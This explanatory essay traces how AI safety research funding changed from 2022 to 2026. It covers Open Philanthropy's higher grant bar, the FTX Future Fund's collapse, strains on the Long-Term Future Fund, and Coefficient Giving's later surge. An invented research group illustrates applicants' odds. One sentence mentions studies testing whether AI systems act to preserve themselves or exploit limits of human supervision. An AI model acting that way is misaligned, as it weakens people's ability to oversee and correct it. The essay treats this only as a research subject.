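By January 2023 Open Philanthropy's grantmakers knew where the new bar was, but applicants also faced other changes that winter. More people were competing for the same money and for the attention of a very small staff, the pause had delayed decisions, and some successful applicants could expect less than they asked for. The smaller funds that a rejected group might try next also depended on Open Philanthropy.

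### An invented group looks for money

Suppose three researchers want to study how to detect deception by language models. They need $300,000 for a year, and their savings run out at the end of March 2023. The group is fictional, but the funders' rules and response times are real. In October 2022 it has three main places to ask:

- The Future Fund. Its open call closed on 21 March, and its staff added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund* saying they had no plans to accept applications again. But a regrantor with enough money left could award the full $300,000, so the group needs to convince only one person, and the fund usually screens such awards within 72 hours.
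- Open Philanthropy. Its grants for technical AI safety (research on the systems themselves, as opposed to policy) are changing hands. According to Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, Karnofsky had handled the larger ones and a colleague, Asya Bergal, the smaller ones. Cotra starts making these grants in October or November, and the group would probably have to reach her directly.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which Bergal also chairs. Anyone can apply at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) gave a median reply time of 29 days. The average grant is only about $35,000, so the group might have to ask for less than it needs.

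In November the Future Fund collapses and Open Philanthropy pauses most new longtermist grants. The group has money until March, so its request is not urgent and would have to wait. It can use Open Philanthropy's special call for Future Fund grantees only if a regrantor had already promised it money. The Long-Term Future Fund is still open, but its queue is growing because many others are in the same position.

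By February 2023 the pause is over and the group has two months of savings left. To get money from Open Philanthropy, it now has to look at least as cost-effective as the weaker grants in tier 4, which the group cannot see. The Long-Term Future Fund is also stricter than before. If the group applies there on 1 February, it would hear back on 2 March at the fund's median reply time, or on 27 March at the mean of 54 days, four days before its savings run out.

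To see how the losses compound, suppose that each funder has a 30% chance of saying yes (again an invented number) and decides independently of the others. The group's chance of getting at least one grant is one minus the chance that every funder refuses.

| Situation | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund | At least one grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 66% |
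| Future Fund closes | 0% | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Open Philanthropy raises its bar | 0% | 16.5% | 30% | 42% |
| Long-Term Future Fund runs short | 0% | 16.5% | 20% | 33% |

If Open Philanthropy had raised its bar by the same amount while the Future Fund was still giving, the group's chance of getting funded would have fallen from 66% to 59%, a loss of about 7 percentage points. With the Future Fund gone, the loss is about 9 points because one fewer funder can support a project that Open Philanthropy rejects.

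Funders do not decide independently. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in a comment on Bergal's post that the fund's managers had little time and sometimes relied on Open Philanthropy's view of a person or organisation. A project that failed at one funder was therefore more likely to fail at the other, and the group's real chances were probably lower than the table shows in every row.

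### More applicants and one grantmaker

The size of Open Philanthropy's queue is unknown, but Cotra described its effect on her work. She began as a grantmaker in the autumn of 2022 and was soon working full-time on what she called "FTXFF bailout grants". She did not turn to a more normal programme until late January 2023.

Until October 2023, Cotra was also the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants, while eight people worked on community growth and five each on biosecurity and AI policy. She thought a good grantmaking team should know the most promising people in its field, hear about most plausible new applicants, consider a large share of them properly, and check what past grants had achieved. She wrote that her team was nowhere near that. It had not had time to open an application form or get to know academics who might move into safety research.

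An AI safety group with no connection to Open Philanthropy had to compete for Cotra's time before it could be considered for a grant. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million of technical AI safety grants in 2022, and thought the figure could fairly easily double with more staff. If she was right, some projects above the new bar went without money in 2023 because nobody had reviewed them. A group that heard nothing could not tell whether its project had gone unreviewed or fallen below the bar.

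Better figures are available for the Long-Term Future Fund. It received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, worth about $9.1 million. The share of successful applications rose from 16% to 30%, but most of the later period came before FTX failed. Bergal took responsibility for much of the growth in applications, having replaced three fixed rounds a year with year-round applications.

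Bergal did blame FTX's collapse for slowing the fund. The collapse brought in more applications, and each decision became harder and mattered more because applicants had fewer alternatives. At least one fund manager was busy with the aftermath. The managers mostly worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, so they had little time for the extra work. Bergal apologised to applicants and changed the form to encourage anyone with an urgent request to apply elsewhere too, which for AI safety researchers in early 2023 often meant Open Philanthropy.

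### Renewals and smaller grants

Existing grantees also had to meet the new bar when their grants ran out. After the January announcement, a commenter asked whether to expect many projects to lose their funding. Karnofsky replied that he expected more discontinuations than usual, but that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan. He did not say how many he expected, and outsiders could not count them because public grant lists do not show refused renewals.

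Advance notice is most useful to a group that can find another funder. A year earlier, a group losing its Open Philanthropy grant could have applied to the Future Fund. In 2023 it was more likely to join the queue of applicants at the Long-Term Future Fund, so the extra months may mainly have helped staff find other jobs.

The higher bar could also mean a smaller grant, as Open Philanthropy had warned in November. No AI safety group seems to have publicly reported receiving a smaller grant for this reason, so the only evidence is the funder's stated intentions.

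EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, discussed the merits of smaller grants with its donors and applicants in August 2023. One commenter said he would rather fund 14 researchers in stages than 10 of similar quality up front. Linch Zhang, a fund manager, replied that many people on three-month grants would spend much of that time looking for other work. Project leads could not easily hire anyone on those terms, and a graduate student might need support for at least a full semester.

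A volunteer organiser, arguing from the applicant's side, took the opposite view and said he would much prefer 30% of his budget to a rejection. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, answered that some applicants already offered several budgets and that his fund managers were willing to adjust them. But he worried that the funder had so much more power that grantees would accept deals they would rather refuse.

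Partial funding is easier to manage for an organisation with ten staff, which can drop its weakest project, than for a researcher whose whole grant is one salary. With half its budget, the invented group could keep all three researchers for six months or two of them for about nine.

Rubi J. Hudson asked whether the bar had risen as much for individuals as for organisations, but got no answer. The limit on time spent investigating tier 5 grants probably worked against individuals. If checking any applicant takes 20 hours, that is one hour per $100,000 of a $2 million grant but one hour per $2,000 of a $40,000 stipend. During the pause, though, small requests had a better chance of an exception.

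The Long-Term Future Fund was short of time. Kagan explained that new organisations with large budgets took especially long to evaluate, so the fund found it easier to support individual researchers. She also said that applicants the managers already knew were much more likely to succeed. A new three-person group could easily be too small for Open Philanthropy but too large for the Long-Term Future Fund.

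Karnofsky's advice to apply anyway was still reasonable. An application may take a few days and a grant may pay for a year, so even a 10% chance of success can be worth the effort. But technical AI safety had no open application form when he gave the advice, and it still had none almost nine months later.

### The special call for Future Fund grantees

Former Future Fund grantees had an easier way to apply. They could use Open Philanthropy's *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* to ask for money the fund had promised, or to replace money they wanted to return to FTX's creditors. They did not have to write a new proposal, but they had to explain what would happen without the money and where else they had applied. Staff applied the usual standard but gave some weight to stability, so a project that had lost its funding could be chosen over an equally good new one. Staff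 also offered to pass some rejected applications to other funders.

Open Philanthropy later reported $753,162 for individual grantees' career transitions. It listed grants to organisations separately, including $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. Five months after the call opened, a commenter asked how many grants it had produced and what they were worth, but no one answered in the comments.

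### The smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund were natural alternatives for rejected applicants, and Open Philanthropy was paying for much of the funds' work. In 2022 it gave 40% of the donations to the Long-Term Future Fund and 84% of those to the Infrastructure Fund, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Parikh and Zhang, 2023). EA Funds had earlier put the Long-Term Future Fund figure at about 45%. The funds received $7.4 million and $10 million respectively, so Open Philanthropy gave roughly $3 million to the first and $8.4 million to the second.

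In August 2023, Parikh announced in *EA Funds organisational update* that the fixed grants would end. For six months, Open Philanthropy would instead give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Bergal and Max Daniel, two fund chairs who also worked at Open Philanthropy, would step down.

Parikh and Open Philanthropy's Claire Zabel gave independence as the reason for the match. With a fixed grant, an extra dollar from a donor might have let Open Philanthropy give a dollar less. Under the match, that dollar brought in two more from Open Philanthropy. Zabel also wanted to support other grantmakers to guard against her team's blind spots while "conserving our support for the projects that seem best to us". Scarcer money may have made that second aim more pressing, but neither of them named the higher bar as a cause.

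The match also magnified any fall in donations, since the fund now lost three dollars for every dollar a donor withheld. Donations had been declining for a year, which EA Funds thought was partly because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly. The market fall that had reduced Moskovitz's fortune was therefore also reducing what the smaller funds received from other donors.

Parikh expected about $120,000 a month in donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, or $360,000 with the match. The fund's managers thought they could spend $1 million a month well. For the Infrastructure Fund he expected $200,000 a month, against a target of $800,000. Over six months, the expected shortfalls were $3.84 million and $3.6 million.

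AI safety researchers were among those waiting for grants. Many participants in the MATS training programme had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue work they had started there. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, said that these applications were urgent and better than usual, and that a lack of money was delaying grants he could already tell were solid. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects he had looked at, but the fund was on track to support far fewer. Open Philanthropy had paid for an earlier MATS cohort in November 2022. Nine months later, the programme's participants were finding it harder to get money for their subsequent research than for training.

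By 21 December 2023 the appeal had raised enough from donors to use up the full $3.5 million match for the Long-Term Future Fund, so Open Philanthropy gave the fund more in four months than in the whole of 2022. The Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its match, less than a third of what it would have received in half a year at the 2022 rate. For small AI safety grants, then, the loss of Open Philanthropy's support meant a difficult year, while the Infrastructure Fund, which supports community projects, had its funding cut much more.

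### Who said the bar had cost them money

Few AI safety groups have said publicly that they were denied a grant because of the higher bar. Applicants rarely publish their rejections, and grantees did not know which tier they were in. Some may also have been reluctant to criticise a funder they would need again. Parikh hoped that a more independent EA Funds would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

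The clearest statements concern the two funds:

- EA Infrastructure Fund, August 2023. Zhang based its $800,000 monthly target on the share of past spending that he believed was above Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. The fund had paid out $13 million in 2022, or almost $1.1 million a month. If he started from that rate, applying the bar removed about a quarter of the spending. Open Philanthropy had given him only brief input, and he had not checked the result with its staff.
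- Long-Term Future Fund, August 2023. Its $1 million monthly target came from a bar that Bergal had estimated after November 2022 by looking at funding gaps across longtermist work. Open Philanthropy's stricter standard was presumably part of that picture, but so was the loss of the Future Fund, and the two cannot be separated. The target matched the $12 million that the fund had paid out in 2022. In practice the managers had to set their bar higher still because they expected to run short.

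Only the Infrastructure Fund's case ties a specific amount to Open Philanthropy's bar. It also shows how one funder's standard can spread, since a project Open Philanthropy had rejected as too weak would then face a similar standard at the next fund. Some of the Infrastructure Fund's grants were for AI safety, including $50,000 for computing equipment and support for safety researchers.

Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, wrote in June 2023 that the funding bar was much higher than a year earlier and that more good projects were missing out. In *We can all help solve funding constraints. What stops us?* he partly blamed the effective altruism movement for neglecting ordinary donors while it relied on a few very rich ones. He did not attribute the shortage to a particular funder or name any AI safety group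 that had missed out.

The closure of AI Safety Support, which had received part of Open Philanthropy's November 2022 money for MATS, does not seem to have resulted from the higher bar. In the discussion of Parikh's announcement, the person who had decided to shut the group down wrote that experience with EA Funds, including as an applicant, was a significant part of the decision, and did not mention Open Philanthropy's bar.

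FTX's failure alone caused some of the other losses. PYMNTS (2023), citing Reuters, reported that Korbinian Kettnaker had to drop out of a PhD programme after the Future Fund collapsed.

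## Checking the result: AI safety spending from 2023 to 2026

Karnofsky had set the longtermist bar by working back from a yearly budget, so one check is whether staff then spent roughly what the budget allowed. If they spent much less, either the bar was too high or something else was holding grants back. Another check is to compare the grants that staff refused in 2023 with those they made later. If Open Philanthropy later funded work no better than what it had refused, it should have funded the earlier work, unless it had no way of knowing that more money was coming. Outsiders can make only the first check, using published totals, because only the funder knows what it refused.

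### The 2023 review of the two portfolios

Staff began reviewing how to divide money between the two portfolios at the end of 2022, and Berger published the outcome in March 2024. Open Philanthropy would keep the higher bar and try to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if enough projects cleared it. Berger did not want to return to what he called the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX era.

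Two of Berger's reasons were the loss of the Future Fund's expected billions and the wide spread in quality among longtermist grants. The third was the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release. The public was now paying attention to catastrophic risks from AI, but Berger still saw little money from other philanthropists. Governments had become more willing to act, and the United States, Britain and Japan had set up AI safety institutes. The pace of progress had also raised his estimate of how much AI would change the world, though some of his colleagues had expected it all along.

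At the estimated growth rate of 50% a year, the supply of projects above the bar would double in a little under two years, so the spending target was cautious. Berger wrote that if that growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to either lower the bar or move the money to another portfolio, and that it had not decided which.

### Flat spending while the fortune recovered

Berger said that grants for catastrophic risks did not increase much in 2023 and that the year's expansion was mostly in staff. This fits Karnofsky's forecast that spending would be "flat or up", so the new bar did not cause a collapse in spending. Former Future Fund grantees and new applicants evidently received most of the money that weaker projects lost.

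Spending was still below budget. Assuming the longtermist share of assets stayed the same, spending fell from about 4% of longtermist capital to below 3%, because available assets had recovered about half of their losses. Even under the 50-year plan, it was supposed to be 5.5%. He had expected spending to start low and catch up, but in the first year it fell further behind.

The shortfall was clearest in technical AI safety. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical research projects in 2024. He thought this was too slow and said the organisation was "now playing catchup". The $50 million was about twice Cotra's estimate for 2022, so the doubling she had thought fairly easy with more staff took two years. About $25 million of the 2024 spending went to benchmarks for AI agents (standard tests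 of how well a model carries out multi-step tasks). If that sum is part of the $50 million, Open Philanthropy gave all other technical research about as much in 2024 as it had given the whole field in 2022.

### What held the money back

Berger attributed the delay mainly to the difficulty of hiring qualified senior staff and to disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved. He did not mention the higher bar.

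The evidence for a staff shortage is strong. By 2022 each member of the longtermist programme staff handled at least three and a half times as much money as in 2019, and technical grants depended on Cotra alone for most of 2023. In 2024 she decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities instead. Open Philanthropy searched for a senior outsider with long technical experience to replace her but failed to find one, and Peter Favaloro, who had worked with Berger on the GiveWell allocation, took over late that year.

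The managers above them were changing too. Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive in 2023 to work on AI risk full-time. Howie Lempel then ran the catastrophic risk programmes as interim director, and Emily Oehlsen, by then Open Philanthropy's president, took over the AI work in March 2025. Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024, but it was short of people experienced enough to lead technical grantmaking.

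The effect of this disappointment is hard to separate from the effect of the higher bar. Staff who think technical research has achieved little will rank new technical proposals low, and a higher bar excludes more low-ranked proposals, including some that would have passed the old one. Berger conceded that staff had been slow to see how progress in AI was raising the value of technical work. A lower bar would have let in more of that work, but also weak proposals in every other area, while better estimates would have let in only the proposals that deserved funding.

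A shortage of staff can also act like a higher bar, especially for small grants. In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that a new AI grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $17,000 an hour over 1,800 working hours. If, for illustration, those grants are on average 1.5 times as good per dollar as the bar, each hour of work adds as much good as an extra $8,300 spent at the bar. A 20-hour investigation then has to add the equivalent of about $167,000 to be worth the time. A $2 million grant does so if it is 8% better than the bar, but a $100,000 grant has to be 2.7 times as good as the bar. Under these assumptions, staff could apply the official bar faithfully and still turn away small projects that were far above it.

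### Evidence that would separate the explanations

In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, a reader named Scott wrote that he did not see how grantmakers could be the bottleneck when he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. It hires people for a month or two to recommend millions of dollars in grants, using fairly simple judgments about which groups seem good and short of money. Scott argued that if this works, Open Philanthropy's successor could do the same, and if it doesn't, Tallinn's fund should stop.

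Muehlhauser answered with several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It wants money from other donors so that it does not depend on one.
- More money would do some good there, but not enough to clear the bar.
- It has become able to spend more since its last grant, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
- Its request is waiting in the queue.

A record of how much money fell under each reason in 2023 and 2024 would largely settle the matter. Lowering the bar would have achieved little if most of the money was in the queue or with grantees nobody had rechecked, and hiring would have achieved little if staff had already investigated most requests and found them below the bar. But Muehlhauser gave no amounts, and his list describes 2026.

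Another test would be to track projects that Open Philanthropy rejected but another funder supported. If they did about as well as Open Philanthropy's own weaker grants, either the bar was too high or staff had misjudged the projects. Muehlhauser said he would be happy to give generous funding to many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees. He suspected that some others would look worse to a grantmaker with more time and context, and he had specific information that counted against a few.

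The year 2025 serves as a rough experiment because the technical team changed how it worked and nobody announced a new bar. Favaloro's team published a detailed list of research directions and invited proposals, aiming to commit at least $40 million within months. It had also changed its approval process to decide faster. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the team's grants totaled $157 million across more than 200 grants that year, up from $46 million in 2024.

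Spending more than tripled in a year without an announced change in the bar, which suggests that the bar was not the main obstacle. The open call helps explain the increase, since technical safety had no application form for most of 2023. But the team had also changed its mind about the research. More capable models let researchers test predictions directly, for example by checking whether a system acts to preserve itself or exploits the limits of human supervision. Berger said that progress was now limited mainly by money and talent, whereas the field had previously lacked useful lines of research. A proposal that fell below the bar in 2023 could therefore have passed the same bar in 2025. The shortage of people and the lack of an open call were probably the main reasons spending had been lower, and pessimism about the research, magnified by the higher bar, was a smaller one.

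A strict bar may also have excluded small projects that would have become important, and that loss would not show up in any of these comparisons. Open Philanthropy's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when a few people affiliated with a Stanford student initiative were running it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Berger wrote that many of the most important grantees had not looked important at the start. A team lead ranking recent grants in the last weeks of 2022 could easily have put such a project near the bottom. But funders remember their successes better than the small grants that led nowhere, so this example does not prove that a looser bar would be worthwhile.

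### From $168 million to more than $1 billion

Later totals are much larger than Berger's $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

| Year | Technical research alone | Technical safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
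|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | not published | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million by September |

Berger's $50 million is compatible with the $168 million because it covers only the technical safety team's grants. The 2025 letter gives the smaller figure more exactly as $46 million. The larger figure also includes security work, such as protecting AI models from theft, and field-building, such as courses, mentoring and career support. Coefficient Giving did not specify whether the $168 million also includes AI policy.

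If the categories nest in this way, spending outside technical research grew by roughly 60%, from about $122 million in 2024 to $194 million in 2025, while spending on technical research more than tripled. Berger's admission of slowness therefore applied to a little over a quarter of the 2024 total, and the rest had been growing at something like the 50% a year he had estimated for good projects.

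Coefficient Giving had not settled on the 2026 jump in advance. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time helping to create organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. Coefficient Giving then committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. As of September, it had made most of its catastrophic risk grants over $20 million since January.

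Commitments overstate yearly spending because many of these grants cover several years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to receive $68 million over three. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will scale up alignment research. That grant makes up about a sixth of the year's expected total.

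Dollar totals measure activity, not the quality of the grants. Coefficient Giving acknowledged this, calling the totals a proxy, and expected to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones.

### Whether the bar has moved

The bar for global health is easy to follow because it is published as a number. It was about 2,100x after the 2023 increase. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reported a slight reduction to about 2,000x. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reported a further cut to about 1,000x, the same level as in 2022 and early 2023.

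A health project worth 1,500x would therefore have failed for almost three years and would pass now. In 2022 Jakob warned against refusing a grant and later approving a worse one, but only when the funder could have predicted the fall in the bar. Good Ventures' available assets rose roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, which would put them at or a little above their 2021 level. In 2026 the managers also began to expect far more money in future from Good Ventures and from new donors. Those expectations had changed greatly within a few months, so the refusals of 2023 and 2024 were reasonable when staff made them.

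The July announcement covered only global health, and Coefficient Giving has published no equivalent change for catastrophic risks. The last clear statement is Berger's from March 2024, that the higher bar would stay. Coefficient Giving still applies a bar of some kind. In May 2026, Muehlhauser mentioned uses of money that were "not above our ROI bar on the current margin", and in September, Coefficient Giving wrote about speeding up decisions on grants "clearly above our bar".

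The level may well have fallen. AI and biosecurity commitments together were $198 million in 2024 and are on course to exceed $1.15 billion in 2026, almost six times as much. At 50% a year, the projects above a fixed bar would have multiplied by only 2.25 in that time. The rest of the growth could have come from several sources:

- Staff may have cleared a backlog of projects that were already good enough.
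- They may have raised their estimates of what AI safety work can achieve.
- They may have created good projects by recruiting founders.
- They may have accepted less value per dollar.

Larger grants make the last of these more likely. Encouraging trusted grantees to plan for bigger budgets saves staff time, but each further million probably does somewhat less good than the one before. The reasons for spending faster also make it more likely. If transformative AI may be only a few years away and many new donors are about to arrive, money saved for later is worth less, so the bar for spending it now should be lower.

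Staff have also relaxed how much evidence they want before approving a grant, which is a separate standard from how much value a project has to promise. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. When a commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked why the organisation wanted more grantmakers when it could demand less thorough investigations, another replied that funders across AI safety were already demanding less than they had a year earlier. Quicker checks let through more projects that only look excellent, so the average grant may get worse even if the official bar stays the same.

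Outsiders are now less able to check this. Belfield could add up Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants in early 2023 because the organization published most of them in a database. A contributor to *Eric Dalva's quick takes* noted that Coefficient Giving features only selected grants on its individual fund pages.

### The review due by the end of 2026

In March 2024 Berger expected to revisit the division of money between the two portfolios before the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving announced no new review on its blog from 8 September to late October 2026. One may be under way in private, since the first took more than a year to become public.

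The split has changed in practice, mainly because both sides have grown. In December 2025 the board approved $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and in July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion, calling the increase a one-off surge. In 2025, AI safety and biosecurity received about $416 million, or around 40%, of the slightly more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed. That share was up from 30% through 2022 and in the middle of the range Karnofsky had assumed.

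AI's share for 2026 is harder to work out because the available figures probably mix promises with payments. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion. But the $1 billion for GiveWell and the $1 billion or more for AI would leave nothing for biosecurity, farm animal welfare or scientific research.

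Because both portfolios are growing, staff can postpone the hardest choice in the review, whether a dollar does more good in one than in the other. They still cannot convert the catastrophic risk bar into the units they use for health, so they could not work out what that bar should be from halving the health bar. Dalva thought the money for GiveWell was a mistake, because he expected higher returns over ten years from areas such as AI and biosecurity. The $1 billion should bring the weakest project GiveWell funds and the weakest one Coefficient Giving funds to about the same value per dollar, but only within global health.

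### How far the money still depends on one fortune

Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025, when they supplied over $200 million. Moskovitz and Tuna have still contributed most of the $7 billion that the organisation has given away. The new donors tend to choose their causes. The first pooled fund, for example, raised $104 million to fight lead poisoning, and staff cannot move that money to AI safety when Meta's shares fall.

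The organisation depends on Good Ventures more for AI safety than it does overall. Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone, plus an unspecified amount from dozens of other funders his colleagues advise.

The wider field has diversified more. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 table on the EA Forum, gives estimates for the main AI safety funders. From 2025 to 2026, Coefficient Giving's grants rise from $400 million to $1 billion, and Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors, goes from $60 million to $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, goes from nothing to $250 million, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, goes from $30 million to $100 million.

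On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money falls from about three quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, so halving its AI giving would cut the total by about 28% in 2026, compared with 37% in 2025. The figures are best guesses and count some grants twice. The Longview forecast is twice the amount for the first half of the year.

Small applicants have benefited less from this growth. The same table lists about $6 million for Manifund, a platform for public grants; $4 million for rapid grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation; and $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid out $12 million in 2022. Together these come to a little over 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

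Much of the new money depends on the value of AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI going public could create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that spending a tenth of this each year would mean giving around $40 billion annually. He had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are many separate individuals. The August 2026 essay *What if the third wave is a puddle* describes charities rushing to prepare for money that may never arrive, and calls this rush the closest thing to a bubble its author had seen in philanthropy.

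Expected money from FTX had also lowered Open Philanthropy's standards in 2022. This time, when Coefficient Giving halved the global health bar, it publicly warned that the expected funding rests on "some extremely volatile assets" and may well not materialise. Good Ventures also has the money for the current surge, whereas FTX never set money aside for the Future Fund. A crash in AI shares would still hurt grantees who have hired staff because of the larger budgets, and several of the donors they might turn to would be losing money at the same time.
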